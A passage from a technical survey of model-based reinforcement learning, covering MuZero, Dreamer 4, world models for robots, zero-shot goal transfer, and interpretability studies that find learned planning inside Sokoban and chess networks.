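| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker took 100 times as much experience as Extended Tiger but only a hundredth as much search, so it is harder to learn and easier to plan in.

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other hides gold. Listening gives a reward of −1 and usually reveals where the tiger is. In the extended version, the gold is worth 30 and the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. The one-step planner assumes that it will act at random after its first action. It therefore expects that if it stood up, it would be equally likely to open either door, for an average reward of −35, even if it knew exactly where the tiger was. This is probably why it scored −0.97, about what an agent gets by sitting and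 listening forever.

On the other problems, the one-step planner did as well or nearly as well. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of modest problems, where an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a companion paper, argues that the approximation can largely preserve AIXI's generality. That claim is doubtful for the predictor, since Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ states, the agent earned more reward as it gained experience and as it was allowed more search. It learned to run from ghosts but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

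### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used the built-in rules of each game to work out the position after every imagined move. Its successor MuZero learns a substitute for those rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions, which they train together as one neural network:

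$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Given a hidden state and an imagined action, $g$ predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes any hidden state and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate $v$ of the reward still to come. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, as long as the rewards, moves and values predicted from it are accurate.

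To choose a move, MuZero runs many simulations through this model. At each point in the tree, a simulation follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far, $P$ is the network's probability for the action, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count earlier visits, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose that two moves both average 0.5 after 100 simulations. One has a $P$ of 0.8 and 90 visits, and the other has a $P$ of 0.2 and 10 visits. Their scores are 0.61 and 0.73, so the next simulation tries the less explored move.

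When a simulation reaches an untried action, MuZero applies $g$ and $f$ once, adds the new state to the tree, and uses $v$ instead of playing on to the end. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, it picks a real move according to how often it chose each one in the simulations.

The search also supplies training data. MuZero trains its move probabilities to match the visit counts of its own searches, so the search and the network improve each other. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without using the games' rules in its search. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, slightly above the best model-free system of the time.

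Search during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to 100 times as long per move as in training. It kept improving, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator. In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 simulations. Even a single simulation, which means following the network's move probabilities without any search, gave good results.

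They also trained the same network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, without search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### How much planning adds during training and use

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero: computing targets for training the policy, picking the moves that generate training data, and picking the agent's moves after training. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Go, Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

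| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to pick moves during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| During training and use | 100 |

Search during training therefore added 43.6 points, and search during use added another 9.7. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, search during use added 7.4 points. Most tasks gained little from search during use, but Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) gained a lot.

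Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still learned reasonable policies for Go and Sokoban. When Hamrick and colleagues increased the search to 625 simulations per move for trained agents, the median reward fell by 4.7 points, possibly because the model's errors accumulated. With the true simulator in place of the learned model, extra search raised the median by only about 2 points.

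Changing the planner had a much larger effect. Breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn, performed very badly even with the true simulator. MuZero's own search mostly follows actions to which the network assigns high probability, where the value estimates are most reliable. Breadth-first search also uses the estimates for actions the agent almost never takes, and one large overestimate is enough to determine which action it chooses.

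Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents on unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pacman. Search with the true simulator helped, especially if the agent had trained on only a few mazes, but the agents still scored well below one trained directly on the new mazes. Planning made up for only part of what the policy and value estimates lacked. However, these agents had learned one task at a time and faced the same task again in most tests, so their policies had already learned much of what a search would find.

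### Better prediction without better control

Designers usually train a world model to give high probability to recorded transitions and then let a planner use it to maximize reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether better prediction leads to higher reward. They compared prediction scores and rewards for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. Better prediction tended to go with higher reward when they scored the models on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data from the whole range of possible situations.

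They then adjusted the last layer of one of the pole-balancing models, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the planner do badly, with a large penalty for worse predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. The altered model led to almost the same plans except around one moment, where a small change ruined the outcome. A prediction score averages over many moments, so it can easily stay high despite a mistake at a decisive one.

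Lambert and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting training toward situations near the best course of action. This improved results with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best course in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of such remedies, notes that one-step prediction is still the right objective in Bayesian theory. That is consistent with Lambert and colleagues' results, because a perfect predictor makes no mistakes for a planner to act on. The mismatch arises when a model has too little data or capacity to predict everything accurately.

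### Plans that work only in the model

The altered model was artificial, but an ordinary planner can find similar weaknesses by itself. Much recent work uses joint-embedding models, which predict a compressed representation of the next camera image instead of its pixels. The planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the representation of a goal image, trying sequences in the model and gradually improving them.

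*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) introduces a test for such planners. It executes the current plan after every round of improvement and counts the problems that at least one of these plans solves. The adversarial rate is the share of these problems on which the final plan fails. In those cases, the planner replaced a working plan with one that the model wrongly rated higher. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, 7 failed this way often enough to need repair.

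*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same problem in planners that improve their actions by following the slope of the predicted score, which soon leads them away from the training data. The paper proposes running the planner's plans and adding the results to that data, which improves coverage of the situations those plans lead to.

The way a planner measures closeness to its goal can also cause errors. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) notes that in every joint-embedding model deployed so far, researchers wrote this measure by hand after training. Such a distance treats all parts of the representation alike, including parts that don't matter for the task. Because the planner ranks its forecasts by this distance, it can choose badly even when the forecasts are good.

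These models also depend more on search than a trained MuZero does, because a predictor without a policy does not output actions. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) found that search at decision time was critical for them, but that designers could cut much of the usual search effort without losing performance.

### A predictor that ignored the actions

A planner can only compare actions if the model's forecasts depend on them. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, found that forecasts can fail to depend on actions even when the model takes them as inputs. Their joint-embedding model has one term for how the world changes by itself and another for the effect of the action. After ordinary training on recorded sequences, the action term was only about 3 percent as large as the other. The target representation came from a recording that already included the action's effects, and the model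 could match it without using the action input.

They then changed the targets. For each recorded situation, a simulator generated the outcome of a new, randomly chosen series of actions, and the model had to predict that outcome. The action term grew to about the size of the other term.

To test whether this was useful, the model had to predict the direction in which a hidden object would be moving five steps later. It was right 77.0 percent of the time when given the correct actions, compared with 73.3 percent without actions and 63.9 percent with wrong actions. A comparison model with a standard recurrent network, trained on the same kind of targets, always gave the same answer and scored 53.0 percent, so the new targets weren't enough for every architecture.

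The experiments were small, with three training runs per model, and no planner used the forecasts. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any situation, which is rarely available outside the laboratory. But the experiments show in practice why AIXI's designer has to mark which symbols are actions, and why marking them isn't enough for a trained network.

### Dreamer 4

Recorded data can be enough, however. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained the agent Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. With mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours, the model still achieved about 85 percent of the improvement in accuracy, on one measure, that it achieved with all the records. The results probably differ from UWM-JEPA's because Dreamer 4 has to predict video in which the effects of actions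 are visible, while UWM-JEPA learns its own targets along with its predictions.

Dreamer 4 learns in three stages. First, the world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions. Then the researchers extend the network to also imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, they freeze the world model and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play. Throughout, the video predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its current task. Hafner and colleagues consider this crucial, because otherwise the model might learn to predict success just because the agent is attempting a task.

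Dreamer 4 does all its planning during training and doesn't search when it acts. Most of MuZero's useful planning also takes place in training. Without practising in the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 test episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model trained on far more data, made the pickaxe in 11 percent.

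Hafner and colleagues also tested the policy before its imagined practice. It already did better than the Gemma agent, although both had only imitated players, so learning to predict video helped even without planning. The imagined practice improved the results further, most of all for the hardest items.

The world model's memory covers less than 10 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Even so, a human playing the model as a game could complete 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model.

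### Robots with video-trained models

Results for planning during use are more mixed. Cosmos Policy, a robot controller adapted from a large video model, produces a sequence of actions together with a picture of the expected result and an estimate of its value. It can sample several sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this on 24 simulated household tasks. Picking the best of four by predicted value gave a success rate of 66.8 percent, compared with 65.9 percent without selection, a difference well within the uncertainty.

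To see how much a perfect choice could have gained, they reset the simulator to 48 saved situations and carried out 16 alternatives in each. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent when choosing with knowledge of the outcomes. The entire difference came from 6 situations, because in the other 42 the alternatives either all succeeded or all failed.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, studied the same controller and found even less to gain. In 82 percent of their 263 situations, the choice of alternative made no difference. Selecting by predicted value was 1.66 points worse than selecting at random. They ran every alternative twice, so they could check whether a good result was luck. Choosing in hindsight gained 7.1 points when they judged the choice by the same runs, but only 1.4 points after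 they corrected for luck. Some of the 10-point gap that Yuan and colleagues found may therefore also be luck.

*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that planning by choosing among imagined futures raised a robot's average success by about 15 percent over five tasks, and by more when the original policy was weak. Fine-tuning the policy helped more than planning did. In *World Action Planner* (2026), which describes a system with several stages of planning, each stage helped more as the tasks became more complex.

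The amount of search also matters. In 30 episodes of a spatial task reported in *ParallelWorld* (2026), an agent succeeded 7 times when it acted directly, 3 times when it always compared two futures, and 11 times when it always compared four. When it adjusted the number of futures to how uncertain each decision was, it succeeded 22 times, but episodes took almost six times as long as when it acted directly. With so few episodes, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

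A planner may also add little if someone else has already done the planning. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found this for computer-use agents that have a tutorial for the task.

### Dividing the credit

Replacing only the predictor or only the planner measures how much that part contributes in combination with the other, and this contribution can vary widely. In MC-AIXI, tree search added 4.94 points of reward per step in Extended Tiger and nothing in the 4×4 grid. It would have added nothing in Extended Tiger either if the predictor had learned nothing about the tiger.

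The division is less clear in MuZero, because search helped shape the network that remains when the search is removed. The 9.7 points that Hamrick and colleagues measured during use are the gain from adding planning to a policy that planning has already trained. Breadth-first search has the reverse problem, since a new planner may fail because the value estimates fit the old one. Such a failure is weak evidence of how well the new planner would perform with estimates trained for it.

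Dreamer 4 comes closer to a controlled test. Its world model stays frozen during imagined practice, so any improvement at that stage must come from the policy. But the network had already learned to imitate players in the previous stage, and it learned to predict rewards from the same data. The final scores therefore don't show how much of the ability to act was present before the practice began.

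In some recent systems there are no separate parts to swap. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes policies and world models as different questions to one predictor. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the next action and $o$ the observation that follows, then

$$p(a, o \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\; p(o \mid h, a).$$

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. A network trained on whole records of behaviour can learn both with the same weights. An experimenter can still query either one alone, but can't remove the other and measure what is lost.

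## Experiments that give a fixed world model new goals

Researchers can also test how separable a world model is from an agent's goal by training the model before choosing any goal, keeping it fixed, and then supplying goals one at a time. If the model's knowledge serves any goal, the resulting agents should do about as well as agents trained for each goal from the start. Researchers call the test zero-shot if the agent gets no further experience of the environment after receiving the goal.

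### Exploring before the goal is known

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that first explores without reward. Its world model predicts compressed representations of future camera images. Five small extra networks each predict the next representation, and the agent looks for situations where their predictions differ.

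Disagreement guides exploration better than prediction error does. If a coin randomly shows 0 or 1, all five networks eventually predict 0.5. Their disagreement falls to zero, but the squared error stays at 0.25, so an agent that looked for errors would watch the coin forever. Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy inside the world model, so the agent can head for places it has never visited but expects to learn from.

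After this phase, the agent receives a reward function. It labels its stored experience with the new rewards, learns to predict them from the model's states, and trains a policy entirely on experience simulated by the model. This takes computation but no further interaction with the environment.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, giving it 3.5 million steps of exploration with images as input. They compared it with Dreamer, which has the same kind of world model but received each task's reward throughout its own 3.5 million steps. The highest possible score is 1,000.

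| Task | Random exploration | Plan2Explore | Dreamer, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 963 | 951 | 970 |
| Cheetah running | 1 | 784 | 889 |
| One-legged hopping | 12 | 433 | 337 |
| Four-legged walking | 130 | 183 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 | 342 | 564 | 695 |

Plan2Explore averages 81 percent of Dreamer's score, but random exploration already reaches 49 percent. Tasks like running needed directed exploration because random movements never produce the right kind of data, but it barely helped in four-legged walking. A little training with rewards closed much of the remaining gap. After 1 million steps without rewards and 150,000 with them, Plan2Explore averaged 92 percent of Dreamer's score on eight tasks, although Dreamer had rewards for all 1.15 million steps.

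### Models that have served only one goal

Sekar and colleagues also took a Dreamer agent that had learned to make the cheetah run forward and gave it three new goals: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer did about as badly as an agent trained on random data, while Plan2Explore did well on all three. Dreamer had collected data mostly about running forward and had also used the reward for running forward to train its model, so the test doesn't separate these two possible causes. The narrow data are the more likely cause, because the model had to reconstruct whole images, not just predict rewards.

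MuZero's model has a much narrower training target, since it only needs to predict rewards, moves and values. *What model does MuZero learn?* tested such models on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual reward.

The model's error for the agent's own policy was close to zero over a few steps and grew with the length of the sequence. The researchers then checked every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the game. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two games, models saved early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agent learned later. A planner using an early model would have had little chance of finding those policies.

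The researchers measured the effect on planning by replacing the learned move probabilities that guide MuZero's search with equal ones, and its value estimates with random play inside the model. Search then failed completely in the spacecraft game and in Breakout. In pole balancing, it did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. When they restored the move probabilities, search did better than the policy alone in two games, but not in Breakout. The probabilities kept the search close to actions for which the model was accurate.

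A new goal would remove much of this protection, because it often requires actions that the old policy avoids. This is an inference from the study's results, because the study never changed a game's rewards. But a model that can't evaluate unfamiliar policies for the goal it was trained on seems unlikely to evaluate them reliably for another.

### Turning a reward into a policy

Plan2Explore has to train a new policy for each goal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a faster method for goals whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers of red and blue balls an agent picks up. For each policy $\pi$ it has learned, the agent stores the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. These are the discounted totals of each feature that it expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.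 The value of the policy is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w,$$

where $w$ lists what each feature is worth. If a policy will collect four red balls and one blue one, and these are worth 1 and −2, its value is 2. When the worth of the balls changes, the agent only has to redo this sum.

The agent gets a new policy by evaluating every action under every stored policy and taking the action with the highest value. Suppose corridor A contains five red balls, corridor B contains five blue ones, and corridor C contains three of each. One stored policy collects red balls and the other collects blue ones. If every ball is now worth 1, the agent chooses C and gets 6, ignoring discounting, although neither old policy would have gone there.

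However, the method improves only one choice at a time. Suppose C leads to a second junction, where the agent can take four red balls, four blue balls, or three of each. Both stored policies would take four balls of one color there, so the estimated value of C is 4. The agent therefore chooses A or B and gets 5, when it could have gotten 6 by choosing C and then taking three of each.

Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent loses little reward on a new goal if that goal is close to one it has already learned. With a discount factor of 0.9 and feature vectors of length at most 1, an agent loses at most 2 units of reward when the two goals' weight vectors are 0.1 apart, not counting approximation errors. In a simulated building where the values of three kinds of object changed 250 times, their agent collected more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies in a simpler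 way. A simulated arm that trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. But its designers had provided the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so every test goal could be expressed in terms of those features from the start.

Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. They start from $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the discounted number of future visits to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Multiplying these visits by the reward in each state and adding them up gives the value of the policy. A full table of visits would be enormous, so the method approximates it with two learned lists of numbers:

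$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the data, $F$ summarizes where the agent will go, and the vector $z$ stands for a goal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes $B$ as a summary of the possible routes to a state. Multiplying both sides by the reward $r(s')$ and summing over states gives the value $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, where $z$ is the average of $r(s')B(s')$ over the data. To pursue a new goal, the agent computes this average once and takes the actions with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$.

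This is quick because the agent has already done the planning during training, when it draws many vectors $z$ and learns a policy for each, together with forecasts of where that policy leads. Neither this method nor successor features needs a world model that can forecast the results of arbitrary plans. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, place both between model-based and model-free learning.

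Touati and colleagues trained agents on three fixed collections of reward-free experience and tested them on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, including a maze and a running cheetah. In most tasks, 10,000 examples of states and their rewards specified the goal. Forward-backward representations averaged 81 percent of the score of TD3, a standard model-free method that was trained on the same data plus each task's rewards. On the best of the three collections, they reached 85 percent. All four environments were deterministic. The comparison measures only how well an agent uses the data it is given, and both methods did badly where the data were poor.

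### Goals that the representation can't express

The choice of features can matter more than their number. Touati and colleagues describe an agent that can step left or right around a ring of positions. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position, are enough for it to reach any point. On a clock face with 12 positions, the goal "stand at 3" becomes an arrow pointing to 3, and the agent moves towards it. But if the goal is to stand at either 12 or 6, the two arrows cancel out, so the goal vector is zero and all actions look equally good.

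The maze experiments produced a similar failure. An agent's horizontal and vertical coordinates describe its position perfectly, but a weighted sum of them always increases in one direction. Such a sum can express the goal of going as far northeast as possible, but not the goal of stopping in the middle. Successor features built on the coordinates couldn't solve the maze.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward function. With a finite vector, though, they guarantee optimal policies only for rewards that are weighted sums of the numbers in $B$. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that compressing a reward function into a short vector must lose information. For successor features, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor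 Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that some guarantees hold even for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) use a world model whose internal state consists partly of explicit symbols. The model predicts reward from these symbols alone, but reconstructs observations from the whole state. They report that it transfers much better than purely neural models, but only to new rewards defined over the same symbols.

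### A simulated human body

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied the forward-backward method to a simulated body with 23 powered joints. Random movement is nearly useless here because the body falls over, so they added about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people, which contained no actions or rewards, and trained the policies to produce similar movements. The agent, Meta Motivo, also trained for 30 million steps in the simulator.

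They then gave it 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 unfamiliar motions to imitate. For comparison, they trained separate agents for each reward, pose and motion.

| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Agents trained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New motions followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Across all the tests, the first version averaged 73.4 percent of the specialists' performance. It performed poorly on movements on the ground, which were very different from anything in the recordings.

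The scores understate Meta Motivo's performance because they don't measure how human-like its movements are. Fifty people who watched clips of the reward tasks judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists succeeded about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83 percent of cases and the specialist's in only 4 percent. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, but Meta Motivo had learned human-like movement from the recordings.

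Adding a planner to a world model was less successful. A planner with a learned model did poorly on every kind of task it attempted. With the true simulator, it averaged 179, but a 300-step episode took at least half an hour, compared with 12 seconds for Meta Motivo.

Broad data alone weren't enough either. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained another forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps that Meta Motivo had collected, without letting it practise or use the recordings as a guide, and it did substantially worse.

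### A robot that plans towards a picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) kept a world model and a planner separate on a real robot arm. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. This network doesn't predict the effects of actions. They froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next representation from the robot's movements. They trained the second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included failed attempts but no rewards or task labels.

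V-JEPA 2-AC is a joint-embedding model. Its planner searches for movements whose predicted result is close to a photograph of the goal, testing 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions and also accepts goal images. Octo had already trained on over a million robot recordings, and they fine-tuned it on the full dataset of which V-JEPA 2-AC used 62 hours. Each percentage below is an average over 20 trials.

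| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

The scores show that a planner with a general model can beat an imitator that had more robot data. They don't show how much performance V-JEPA 2-AC gives up for its flexibility, because nobody trained a specialist for these tasks. The amount of training video doesn't fully explain the results. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours and then on the same robot dataset, never completed a pick-and-place task when Assran and colleagues used it for planning. However, they gave Cosmos a smaller search, with 80 candidates per round, because even that took four minutes per movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

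The researchers still did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the robot's directions of movement from the image. Using photographs as goals is also limiting, since a photograph can show where a cup should end up but not how gently the robot should put it down.

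### Transfer to a game with long chains of goals

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 ways of exploring without rewards, using a newer Dreamer model. On 25 control tasks where the agent senses its own joints, many of these methods matched an agent trained with the reward. They did much worse in Craftax Classic, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best agent reached 51 percent of the score of one trained on the game, and many methods did no better than random exploration.

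In the experiments where transfer worked well, the data covered the behaviour that the new goal required, no single reward had shaped the model, and the goal depended on something the model represented. The first and last of these conditions are harder to meet in Craftax. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, a player first needs wood, a table and a wooden pickaxe, and an explorer that rarely gets that far collects little data about what comes next. Keller and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the model's weak memory for events far apart in time. Transfer between standing, walking and running worked well from images too, so images alone don't explain the poor result.

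The knowledge was still useful as a starting point. After another 500,000 steps with rewards, the best explorer scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The steps saved on a single goal are fewer than the 5 million used for exploration, but if every new goal saved as many, the total saved would exceed 5 million by the second goal.

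More practice inside the model couldn't replace this experience. When Keller and colleagues increased the number of policy updates in the fixed Craftax model from 5,000 to 50,000, the agents did better at first but learned less from real play afterwards. With 500,000 updates, the initial scores stopped improving and the agents learned even less from real play. In the walking tasks, more imagined practice improved both initial scores and later learning. Keller and colleagues suggest that the Craftax model was accurate about familiar situations but not about the steps needed for further progress, so longer training committed the policy more firmly to what the model already covered.

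## Planning found inside networks built without a planner

An agent's behaviour can show that it has a world model, but not whether it uses that model to plan or follows stored answers. To find out, researchers have looked inside several networks built without a planner.

Such studies can uncover three different abilities in a network. Look-ahead means representing a later step and using it to choose the present one. Search means comparing courses of action and keeping the better one. Goal pursuit means working toward the same outcome from many situations, changing actions to suit each. A chess player who has memorized one trap looks ahead without searching. Someone who compares two lines of play in a single puzzle is searching, but may not care about winning the next game.

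The training method also matters, because reinforcement learning favours any internal process that brings more reward. Finding a planner in a reward-trained network is therefore weak evidence that prediction alone would produce one. Networks that learned to predict text or imitate recorded moves are better evidence about pure predictors.

### Routes in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone. Its three layers of memory cells are laid out like the board, and the network runs through them three times before each move.

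The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read information out of a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were reading information the network had computed.

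To test whether the agent used these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and the first step of the long route as one it would take. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, against 4 to 32 percent for random ones.

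The edits marked only the start of the long route and the network filled in the rest, which suggests that it was using more than a collection of learned reflexes. The routes that Bush and colleagues decoded also became more accurate when they kept the agent still for its first five steps. The agent's ability to solve more levels after such a pause appeared during training along with the route representations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had found that a similar network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes paces in cycles, which gives it more time to compute, and they showed that training encourages this pacing.

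The strongest evidence against simple reflexes comes from the connections that build the routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that individual channels of the network's memory represent movement in a single direction. A route starts as activity next to a box or a target. Learned connections then extend it square by square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two ends meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it so another can replace it.

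When two routes are equally short, both are active at first. Their directions inhibit each other, and the slightly stronger route soon suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore searches, at least among routes. This mutual inhibition plays roughly the role of a maximum in AIXI's formula. One can delete the maxima from the formula and keep the predictor, but the inhibition is spread through the same learned weights as everything else in the network.

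The network also depends on these channels. When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

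Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal. Its internal goal differs slightly from the training reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The route channels don't represent this penalty, and the network usually chooses short routes only because their two ends meet sooner. The network was trained on 10×10 boards, but it could solve a 40×40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes. These results are good evidence that the network pursues a goal across many levels of one game, but nobody tested whether the same machinery could pursue a different goal.

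### Later moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that gives a probability for every legal move. The network had learned by imitating a planner, because its developers trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version.

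Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb wouldn't solve. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

Leela stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test how much a future move matters. They made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into Leela's processing of the original board. In a middle layer, doing this to the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Doing it to the most influential of the squares not directly involved would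 reduce that 50 percent only to about 37 percent.

They also found an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) that often carries information from the second move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this single link lowered the probability of the correct move enough to turn 50 percent into 18 percent or less. A probe identified the second move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

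Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela looks ahead in difficult puzzles, but they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting the activations for the later move of one solution often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to decode.

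A learned shortcut is harder to rule out here than in Sokoban. The attention head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and other heads matter more in other positions. Leela may have learned many tactical patterns, each of which includes the squares of later moves. Cruz admits that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments show that Leela takes some alternatives into account, but not that it has a general procedure for searching among them.

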